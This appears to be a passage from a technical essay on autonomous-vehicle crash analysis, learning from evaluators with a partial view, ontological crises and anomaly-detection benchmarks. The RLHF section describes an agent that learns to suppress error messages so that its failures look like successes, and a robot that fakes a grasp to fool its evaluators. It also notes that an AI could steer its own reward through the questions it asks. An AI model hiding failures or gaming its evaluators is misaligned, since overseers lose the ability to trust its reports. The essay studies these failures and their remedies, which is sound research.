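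If Uber had removed only action suppression, so that the software braked from 1.2 seconds before impact under its existing limits, the car would have hit her at roughly 33 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit would have kept the brakes from reaching full force in time. If the software had also used the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. These are rough calculations from the published speeds, but they show that the jerk limit mattered at least as much as action suppression.

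The Volvo also had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its emergency braking on. The braking started 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations, and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not need to stop.

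Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so its results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. In Volvo's simulation, the emergency brakes started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. Much of the difference therefore came from what each system did after recognizing the emergency.

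The operator had more time than either system needed. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when the woman had just entered the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This deadline looks cautious, because the car was still nearly 40 metres away about 2 seconds before impact, and it needed only about 22 metres to stop under full braking.

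The operator in Tempe could have seen the pedestrian early enough to brake. She had a clear line of sight, and a police officer who drove the same car slowly towards the site on a later night could make out a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet. That officer knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might have noticed the pedestrian from a shorter distance. But the operator was looking down from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving.

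The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

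Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. It had already used in-car video to catch 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet it rarely checked the recordings. The software's misreading created the danger, but an attentive operator, a second person in the car or functioning emergency brakes might each have prevented the death.

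### Whether the Tempe data contained the hazard

Under the ideal-interpreter test, the Tempe crash was a misinterpretation from at least 4 seconds before impact. The lidar and radar had detected the woman by then, and her changing position was enough to show that she was crossing. Only the forward camera's data might suggest that she was missing from the input, because its video does not show her until about 2 seconds before impact, more than 3 seconds after the lidar and radar detected her.

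Uber's own simulation supports this reading. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal. The company reported that, in the simulation, the September 2018 version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted her path correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which would have prevented the crash.

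The NTSB describes this simulation in two slightly different ways. In the automation report, it says that Uber ran the new software on sensor data from the crash. If so, the new software found the pedestrian in the same data, which comes close to showing directly that the original software misinterpreted what the sensors recorded. In the final report, the NTSB says that Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash, including the pedestrian's known positions. A simulated scene might have produced cleaner data than the real sensors did.

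The simulation result was Uber's claim about its own product, and its engineers knew what the software had to find. The new version contained several changes, so the simulation can't show which of them mattered. It also can't show how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

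### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

In San Francisco, the car had the right label, and the failure began when the scene changed abruptly. Cruise (2024) released two accounts of the crash together, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company had told regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent on what the car had done. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its published analysis leaves out many confidential details of the driving system, including much of how the car detects a collision.

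The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. A woman stepped into that crosswalk against the pedestrian signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. The times below are relative to when the Cruise car first touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
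|---:|---|---:|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
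| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was accurately tracking both of them and had predicted paths consistent with a collision. But its planner considered only whether either of them would enter the car's own path. Exponent found that it did not consider that they might hit each other, and the software had no way to represent that one road user was about to hit another and might throw her into another lane. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car sped up by 1.5 mph in the 2.65 seconds before it braked.

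The first stage was a misinterpretation because an ideal interpreter would have braked, even though it could not have predicted exactly where she would land. A car that hits a person at over 20 mph can throw them several metres, and slowing down behind a crash has little downside.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. A system that braked in response to the Nissan hitting her would have had about 2.1 seconds to do so. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first, and even harder to reconcile with a January 2024 blog post in which Cruise said its car had unavoidably struck her.

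The case that a human driver would also have hit her is stronger. Exponent assumes that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, then adds 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking. Adding the braking time is too pessimistic, because a car covers less ground while it slows and the 0.78-second deadline already accounts for this. A driver who responded in exactly 2 seconds would have met the deadline with about a tenth of a second to spare. Most drivers in that range would have missed it, so the firm's conclusion probably holds for a typical driver but not for the quickest.

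Even if the car had reacted as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane, it would have had no time to spare. It reacted half a second later, because it detected something in the space ahead. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car "braked aggressively" before contact, but braking had reduced its speed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

### A frontal impact read as a side impact

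After an impact, Cruise's software used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact to determine which part of the car had been hit. Tracking of the woman had become intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her, and the software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her.

By then she was lying face down, and only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, was in view of the lidar sensors that supported this tracking. The tracked position therefore did not match her real one, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

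For the part of the software that located the impact, this was close to a missing input, because the lidar data showed only her leg and the position the software received was wrong. But the car as a whole had received the information it needed, just as cars that filter out some radar echoes still receive them. The cameras had shown her on the ground in front of the car, and another part of the software had just braked because the space ahead was occupied. The left front wheel then ran over her, activating the anti-lock brakes 0.23 seconds after contact. An ideal interpreter would have combined these signals and concluded that the impact was frontal.

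The software had stopped recognizing her as a person, but this did no harm at this stage because Cruise had designed its collision response to treat every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. That precaution would have helped with Tempe's changing labels, but it did not protect against an error about where the pedestrian in San Francisco was.

Once she was under the car, most of her body was out of the sensors' view, but her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side until the car came to rest. Exponent found that the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. In principle, the car could also have used memory. A controller that kept a belief state would have recorded that a person was in front of the car, that the car then hit something, and that she had not reappeared anywhere else. It would have assigned a high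 probability to her being underneath, even with no view of her body.

People who reviewed the data reached the same conclusion within hours. At 3:45 the next morning, after looking at data from the company's remote assistance centre, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it and that its video could be seen moving vertically. Notes from a later internal interview record that a remote operator could "see and hear the bumps", though Quinn Emanuel could not verify this. The reviewers had hindsight, but the visible legs, the bump and the missing pedestrian were all sound reasons for the car to stay stopped at the time.

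The public took longer to learn of the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

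### A pull-over that was safe only if the reading was right

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After some collisions the car made an emergency stop and stayed there, and after others it pulled over to avoid blocking traffic. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. Pulling over can be sensible when a person has been knocked clear of the car, but it causes a second injury when the person is underneath.

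The map also had the edge of the lane wrong. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, which met the location requirement for a pull-over, but because of the map error, the software rejected the spot and drove on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misreading the impact.

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which activated the traction control 3.8 seconds after first contact. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that a monitor registered a fault and triggered an immediate stop. Nothing in the record suggests that the car stopped because it recognized a person. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

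The comparison of harms in the earlier braking example also applies here. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane unnecessarily, a car should pull over only when the chance that a person is underneath is below one in 1,000. A car cannot be nearly that certain if it has just hit something it must treat as a person and cannot locate that person now. Cruise's software acted on its single best interpretation of the impact, and nothing in the published analysis indicates that it accounted for the chance that this interpretation was wrong.

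Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems after estimating that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise says in the recall report that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The company does not explain whether the update locates impacts more accurately or keeps the car stopped when the location is uncertain. Only the second change would protect someone whose position the software still gets wrong.

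## When the training signal has the same gap as the model

Engineers could work out what the software got wrong in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes because they had the full recordings and knew how each crash ended. The people who supply training labels and rewards rarely have that information. They often see only what the machine's sensors recorded, and sometimes less, so the machine can learn their mistakes.

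### Labels that miss the same pedestrians

Suppose annotators label 1,000 foggy images, each containing one pedestrian, and spot only 900 of them. A network that reports the same 900 gets a perfect score, while one that finds all 1,000 loses points for 100 false alarms, even though all 100 are real people. Training therefore rewards the network for copying the annotators' misses. If the same people labelled the test images, the test won't reveal the problem.

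Annotators could find more of the missing pedestrians by checking the lidar data or by watching the next few seconds of video as the car gets closer. But if the original images contain no trace of a pedestrian, better labels only train the network to guess, as happens when a learner copies an expert who has information it lacks.

### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

An evaluator's limited view can do more harm when a machine learns by trial and error, because the machine may find behaviour that looks good only from where the evaluator is watching. This happened in 2017 to researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were testing the method in Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In this method, a person watches two short clips of a machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program finds a reward function that explains the person's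 choices, the machine practises to maximise that reward, and the cycle repeats with new clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour.

In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The evaluators preferred those clips, so the reward function gave them high scores and the robot kept producing them. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

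This is aliasing on the evaluator's side, because a hand around the object and a hand in front of it should get different rewards but look much the same on screen. OpenAI doesn't say whether a very careful viewer could have told them apart without the lines, perhaps from a shadow. But collecting more choices from people watching the same picture would only have strengthened the reward for the false grasp. Someone first had to notice that the robot wasn't holding anything, and the fix then had to improve what the evaluators could see.

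### What an evaluator with a partial view teaches

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that OpenAI used in its experiment and that developers now use widely to train chatbots. In their setting, the agent sees the full state of the world, but the person judging it does not.

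Let $x$ be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, $G(x)$ its true value to the person, and $y = O(x)$ the part she sees. She can't be sure what happened, so she assigns a probability $B(x' \mid y)$ to each sequence of events $x'$ that might lie behind what she saw. To her, the attempt appears to be worth

$$G_{obs}(x) = \sum_{x'} B(x' \mid O(x))\, G(x')$$

When a human evaluator compares two attempts, she usually picks the one with the higher apparent value, $G_{obs}$, and she does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats $G_{obs}$ as the true value, $G$. Given enough comparisons, it trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks to her.

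Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both compared with the policy that is actually best. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better partly because the person overestimates its work more. In *overjustification*, the agent gets the person to underestimate its work less, but does worse work as a result. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

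At least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. Write $J$ for a policy's true average value, $J_{obs}$ for its apparent average value, and $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for the average amounts by which the person over- and underestimates it. Then

$$J_{obs} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The policy that RLHF picks has a higher $J_{obs}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

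In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software while a person reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1. The agent can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. The person dislikes that, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

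If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. A person who considers these equally likely values such a log at −2. An honestly logged failure has a total of −4, so hiding it makes the agent look better by 2. The table gives the average values for this case, in which the installation works half the time, and for a second case with a less reliable installation and a more suspicious person.

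| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---:|---:|
| **CUDA works 50% of the time; person is 50% sure that silence hides a failure** | | |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| **CUDA works 10% of the time; person is 90% sure that silence hides a failure** | | |
| Stops | 1.0 | −4.4 |
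| Installs CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding no longer earns more reward once the person is more than about 83% sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure. In the second case, the person's suspicion causes a different failure, called overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks like hiding something. It therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because that failure would at least appear in the log.

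This model assumes that the person's beliefs don't adjust to the agent. If she knew exactly which policy it followed and reasoned perfectly, the true and apparent averages would match. She would realise that if an agent always tries to install CUDA and always suppresses errors, a silent log means the installation failed. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for her to know that much. They cite two other research groups that in 2024 reported similar deceptive behaviour in language models whose evaluators had a partial view or limited time.

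One remedy is to tell the training algorithm what the person could and couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. In four test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, the corrected version failed and the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm can learn only the average value of the two outcomes from the person's choices. It can then wrongly assign a high value to success with suppression, and more comparisons won't correct the mistake.

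Real evaluators would be harder to model, since nobody assigns a probability to every possible state of a computer or a street. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easily collected judgements with a few from people who see everything, which are harder to collect. For the robot hand, that could mean occasionally checking with a second camera.

### Whether a perception failure is an alignment failure

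AI researchers disagree about whether a system must do what people want to count as *aligned*, or only try to. The Uber car in Tempe was supposed to avoid people but failed to recognize that one was crossing, and whether researchers call a failure like that misalignment depends on which definition they use.

In the best-known narrow definition, from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an AI is aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned assistant may also overlook a harmful side effect because it doesn't know enough about the world. Learning more would improve the assistant without making it more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property *intent alignment*, which makes it easier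 to distinguish from broader uses of "alignment".

He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but argues that it would include many problems that are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. Perception failures support his point about techniques. A better camera makes a car that is trying to avoid people safer, but it could also make a system that is trying to look good better at fooling its evaluators. An engineer who uses one name for both problems may choose the wrong remedy.

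Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind set a broader standard in a 2018 blog post. *How DeepMind Plans to Build Safe AI* (2018) quotes them as saying that the goal of safety research is to design systems that "reliably function as intended". As Vika noted in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), they divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance, which roughly mean stating the right purpose, staying safe in unexpected conditions, and being able to monitor and control the system. They were writing about safety as a whole, but people who use "alignment" broadly apply much the same test. Any departure from intended behaviour fails it, so a car that doesn't recognize a pedestrian fails whatever it was trying to do.

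The best argument for the broad usage is that people can check a machine's behaviour but can't directly observe what it is trying to do. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI, and that asking what a very limited system is trying to do may not make sense. The question makes some sense for Uber's software, which had a planner with an explicit rule against collisions. It is much harder to answer for an end-to-end network, which has no separate planner to inspect. The narrow definition could also mislead people, because many would take "aligned" to mean "safe", and a car that runs someone over can still count as aligned under that definition.

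The narrow usage is more helpful for finding the cause of a failure because it separates gaps in the machine's view from gaps in the evaluator's. A car can have the right aim even if its sensors or concepts leave something out, but training can give a machine the wrong aim if the evaluator's view is incomplete. The robot hand learned to look as if it were holding an object, while its evaluators wanted it to actually hold one. It was therefore plausibly misaligned even on Christiano's definition, although the failure began because a person couldn't judge depth. The software-installing agent is a clearer case because it has access to the full state and still hides its failures.

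A system can also learn the wrong goal when neither it nor its evaluators are missing any information. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose a robot learns to deliver parcels to a green door, and in every training building the green door is at the end of the corridor. The robot sees the door clearly, and its evaluators reward only correct deliveries. In a new building, the green door is halfway along the corridor. The robot detects the door but drives past it and leaves the parcel at the far end, because going to the end earned just as much reward in training as going to the green door.

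To tell a wrong goal from a perception failure, engineers could give the robot the true position and colour of every door. A robot that had failed to see the door would then deliver the parcel correctly, but one that had learned the wrong goal would still go to the end of the corridor. The wrong goal counts as misalignment under either usage of the term. The test works only if engineers can replace the robot's perception without changing its goal. In an end-to-end network, a shortcut such as "end of the corridor" could be part of how the network recognizes a door, part of its goal, or both.

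### When the goal's own concepts stop fitting

In the cases so far, people knew what they wanted, even when they couldn't tell whether they were getting it. The problem is harder when the goal relies on concepts that turn out to be wrong or too coarse. Engineers can add a concept that a perception system lacks, but a goal written in the old concepts may then become unclear.

An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects and states in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new ontology but its goal is defined in terms of the old one. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature and calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal refers to before it can pursue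 it.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the room itself, which the readings only represent, and an agent may find ways to manipulate the readings. The robot hand shows this risk, since it was rewarded for an image that looked like a grasp.

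De Blanc instead translates the goal from the old model to the new one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor. It can move left or right, and its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program searches for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new cell $j$, the probability $\phi(i \mid j)$ that it corresponds to old cell $i$. It also searches for a map in the other direction, and chooses the pair that lets each model best predict the other's movements and sensor readings. If $U_0$ is the old goal, the new one is

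$$U_1(j) = \sum_i U_0(i)\, \phi(i \mid j)$$

In the best of ten runs, new cells 1 and 2 corresponded to old cells 1 and 2, and new cells 4 and 5 corresponded to old cells 3 and 4. New cell 3, in the middle, corresponded about equally to old cells 2 and 3. The old goal gave a value of 1 to old cell 4 and nothing to the rest, so the new goal gives a value of 1 to new cell 5. The agent goes to the right end, as its designer would expect.

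The same map gives a less obvious answer if the designer had told the agent to stand in cell 3. The translated goal gives new cell 4 a value of 1 and new cell 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent stands in new cell 4, one step from the right end. But the designer might have meant two steps from the left end, which is new cell 3. Both descriptions fit cell 3 in the four-cell corridor, so we can't tell from the original goal which one the designer meant.

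De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A faster program would still have to choose between the two readings of "cell 3", and the agent's observations of the corridor can't show which one the designer meant.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, studies the same problem under the name *model splintering*. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, he argues that most labels describe a bundle of features that usually occur together. When those features stop occurring together, the label splinters, and so does any reward that depends on it. In one of his examples, an AI has to make people happy. After each conversation, people click a button to say whether they were happy with it, and the click determines the reward. The AI later starts to track smiles and finds that they match the clicks almost perfectly in its training data, so the reward could have been about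 either feature.

The choice matters once the AI can do things that separate the two. Suppose it has three options:

| Option | People who click "happy" | People who smile | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Have a helpful conversation | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pester people until they click | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Tell jokes that make people forget the survey | 40% | 90% | 65% |

An AI that maximises clicks pesters people, and one that maximises smiles tells jokes. Armstrong proposes measuring how far such candidate rewards conflict. One way is to compare what the AI could achieve by pursuing each reward separately with what it could achieve by pursuing their average. Here the separate maxima are 95% and 90%, which average 92.5%, but no single option averages more than 80%. The difference would be close to zero in the training data, so a difference of 12.5 percentage points shows that the reward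 has splintered.

Once the AI detects a conflict, it can act conservatively or ask for advice. To act conservatively, it can choose the option whose lower score is highest. That option is the helpful conversation, since the other two have lower scores of only 30% and 40%. Armstrong would also have the AI ask people the questions that best distinguish the candidate rewards, such as whether a smile counts if nobody fills in the survey.

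The same difficulty occurs on a smaller scale when engineers add scooter riders to a car's list of labels. They then have to decide whether each rule the car applies to "pedestrians" also covers scooter riders. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places such modest changes on a continuum with changes in the basic model of physics.

An AI can detect a conflict only between features it represents. If it tracks clicks but not smiles, it can mistake pestering people for success, and it has no reason to ask anyone.

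Advice is also limited by what the adviser can see. A person watching the robot hand through the original camera would have approved the false grasp if the robot had asked. Armstrong adds that if a more capable AI can predict how people will answer each question, it can choose its own reward by choosing what to ask. He suggests training it on questions labeled as manipulative or honest, but people also provide those labels, and a sufficiently capable AI could predict them too.

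## Detecting that a scene is not understood

A car can slow down or ask for help in a scene it does not understand only if its software detects the problem. Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unfamiliar data while the car drives, so that a road sign absent from the training data could trigger an alarm instead of being mistaken for a known sign. Such a monitor computes an *anomaly score* for each image, object or pixel and flags anything above a threshold. Engineers call an input unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*. Finding objects that belong to none of the known classes is a narrower task called *open-set detection*.

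### Three ways to compute an anomaly score

The cheapest scores use numbers that the classifier already produces. If $P(k)$ is the softmax share for label $k$, the *maximum softmax* method flags an object whose top label has a low share:

$$A_{soft} = 1 - \max_k P(k)$$

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), by Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult, found that a threshold on this share helps somewhat but does not deal with fooling images, which are patterns that a network labels confidently even though they look like nothing in particular. The threshold would also miss the horse in the earlier example, whose softmax shares matched a real car's.

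Two other measures keep the difference in raw scores $a_k$ that softmax discards. One is the highest raw score, known as the *max logit*, and the other is the sum inside the energy formula. With $K$ labels, they are never far apart:

$$\max_k a_k \;\le\; \ln \sum_j e^{a_j} \;\le\; \max_k a_k + \ln K$$

With 19 labels, the gap is at most 2.9, and either measure separates the horse from the car.

Distance-based methods use the layer just before these scores, where the network represents each image as a list of several hundred numbers, $\psi$. The best-known version works as follows:

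1. Run the training images through the network and record $\psi$ for each.
2. Compute the average $\mu_k$ for each label, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how images vary around those averages.
3. For a new image, measure the distance to every average, and use the smallest as the anomaly score:

$$A_{dist} = \min_k\, (\psi - \mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\psi - \mu_k)$$

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to differences in numbers that vary little. Suppose $\psi$ has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a new image lies 2 units from the nearest average on both. The score is $4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17$, and 16 of that comes from the number with the smaller variance.

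Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar images, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. If $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels, the disagreement among $M$ networks is

$$A_{dis} = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m P_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(P_m)$$

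If one network gives 99% to "car" and another gives 99% to "pedestrian", the disagreement is about 0.64. If both give 50% to each label, the disagreement is zero because both outputs mark the object as ambiguous. The maximum softmax of the averaged output is 50% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters because an ambiguous object and a new kind of object are separate problems. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists both among the threats to a classifier, along with unreliable labels and sparse training data. But networks can also give the same wrong answer, as Haklidir's five networks could when a hidden vehicle appeared as zeros.

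Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. The intuition is that every detector treats some images as normal, and a new kind of object may produce only images of that sort. The paper examines generative models, which can be used as detectors because they estimate how probable an image is. These models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than the images they learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimates.

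### What a threshold costs at ten frames a second

Suppose the anomaly scores of ordinary frames follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of frames that contain an unfamiliar object follow the same curve centered on 3. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, nearly all of them ordinary.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar frames missed | False alarms per hour |
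|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.36 | 5% | about 3,100 |
| 2 | 16% | about 820 |
| 3 | 50% | about 49 |
| 4 | 84% | about 1 |

None of these thresholds is usable if the car brakes at every alarm. The car could instead brake only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, a threshold of 2 would give a false alarm about once every two and a half hours. An unfamiliar object in view for three seconds would almost certainly produce three flagged frames in a row, and waiting for the two extra frames would delay braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

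Errors in successive frames are correlated. A patch of fresh tar that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange in the next 20. If a car at 50 km/h passes one such patch per kilometre, it gets about 50 false alarms an hour, and waiting for a third frame before raising an alarm removes hardly any of them. Software can make better use of video by using changes in an object's appearance as the car approaches. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), methods that used several frames outperformed those that used single images, particularly on longer sequences.

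### Benchmarks for unknown obstacles

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark that many researchers now use to compare these detectors on road scenes. A detector gives every pixel an anomaly score, which the organisers compare with private labels. The anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, with 26 types of object that fit none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street images. The objects can be anywhere in the picture. The obstacle track has 327 photographs, some taken at night or in snow, of things on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Only the road area counts towards the obstacle score.

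The table gives two measures for each track. *Average precision* is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, averaged over all thresholds. Random scores would get about 14% on the anomaly track and 0.3% on the obstacle track, because unknown objects make up those shares of the pixels. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects. The last two rows come from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* by He, Tang and colleagues (2026), who developed VL-Anomaly. The other rows come from Chan and colleagues.

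| Method | Anomalies: average precision | Anomalies: false alarms | Obstacles: average precision | Obstacles: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disagreement between networks | 17.7% | 91.1% | 1.1% | 77.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 87.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Maximum softmax | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7% | 14.6% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
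| VL-Anomaly | 95.1% | 3.5% | 91.0% | 0.6% |

The general-purpose scores did badly, and disagreement between networks was barely better than chance on the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues point out that Mahalanobis distance does worse when the road surface differs from those in training, because a new surface is also far from the averages. Maximised entropy and VL-Anomaly did much better, using networks that were also trained on objects from other photo collections as stand-ins for the unknown. Their designers in effect made the kind of assumption that Zhang and colleagues show to be necessary. These detectors should work well on objects that differ from a street scene in the same way as the training objects.

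The two papers' results are only roughly comparable. Chan and colleagues measured an average precision of 33.1% on the anomaly track for ODIN, an older variation on maximum softmax, while He and colleagues give 91.5%. He and colleagues may have applied it to a stronger network.

A false-alarm rate of 0.6% is also high for this task, because obstacles cover only about 0.12% of each image in the obstacle track, while the harmless road around them covers 39%. At that rate, VL-Anomaly flags about two harmless pixels for every obstacle pixel it finds. Performance also looks worse when whole obstacles are counted. In 2021, maximised entropy missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even though Chan and colleagues required only a little over a quarter overlap between the flagged region and the true one. It also flagged 151 false regions, almost one for every two images. The organisers had chosen the threshold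 that gave the best pixel score on the test images, which nobody can do in advance for the images a car will encounter.

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that the established benchmarks have too little variety in weather, scenery and objects, and introduces a more varied one, ComsAmy. Chan and colleagues themselves exclude 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather from their main results, and they warn that a high score does not guarantee safety.

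### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that detectors based on a classifier's scores flag strange objects mainly because familiar features are absent from the image, not because the network responds to new ones. For example, a network trained on cars learns features that respond to wheels, windscreens and number plates, and its score for "car" is a weighted sum of those features. A horse activates few of them, so every label gets a low score and the detector raises an alarm, even though the network has no feature for a mane or a hoof.

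Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. Images from the known classes activated about ten features above a set level, and images from the new classes activated about six.

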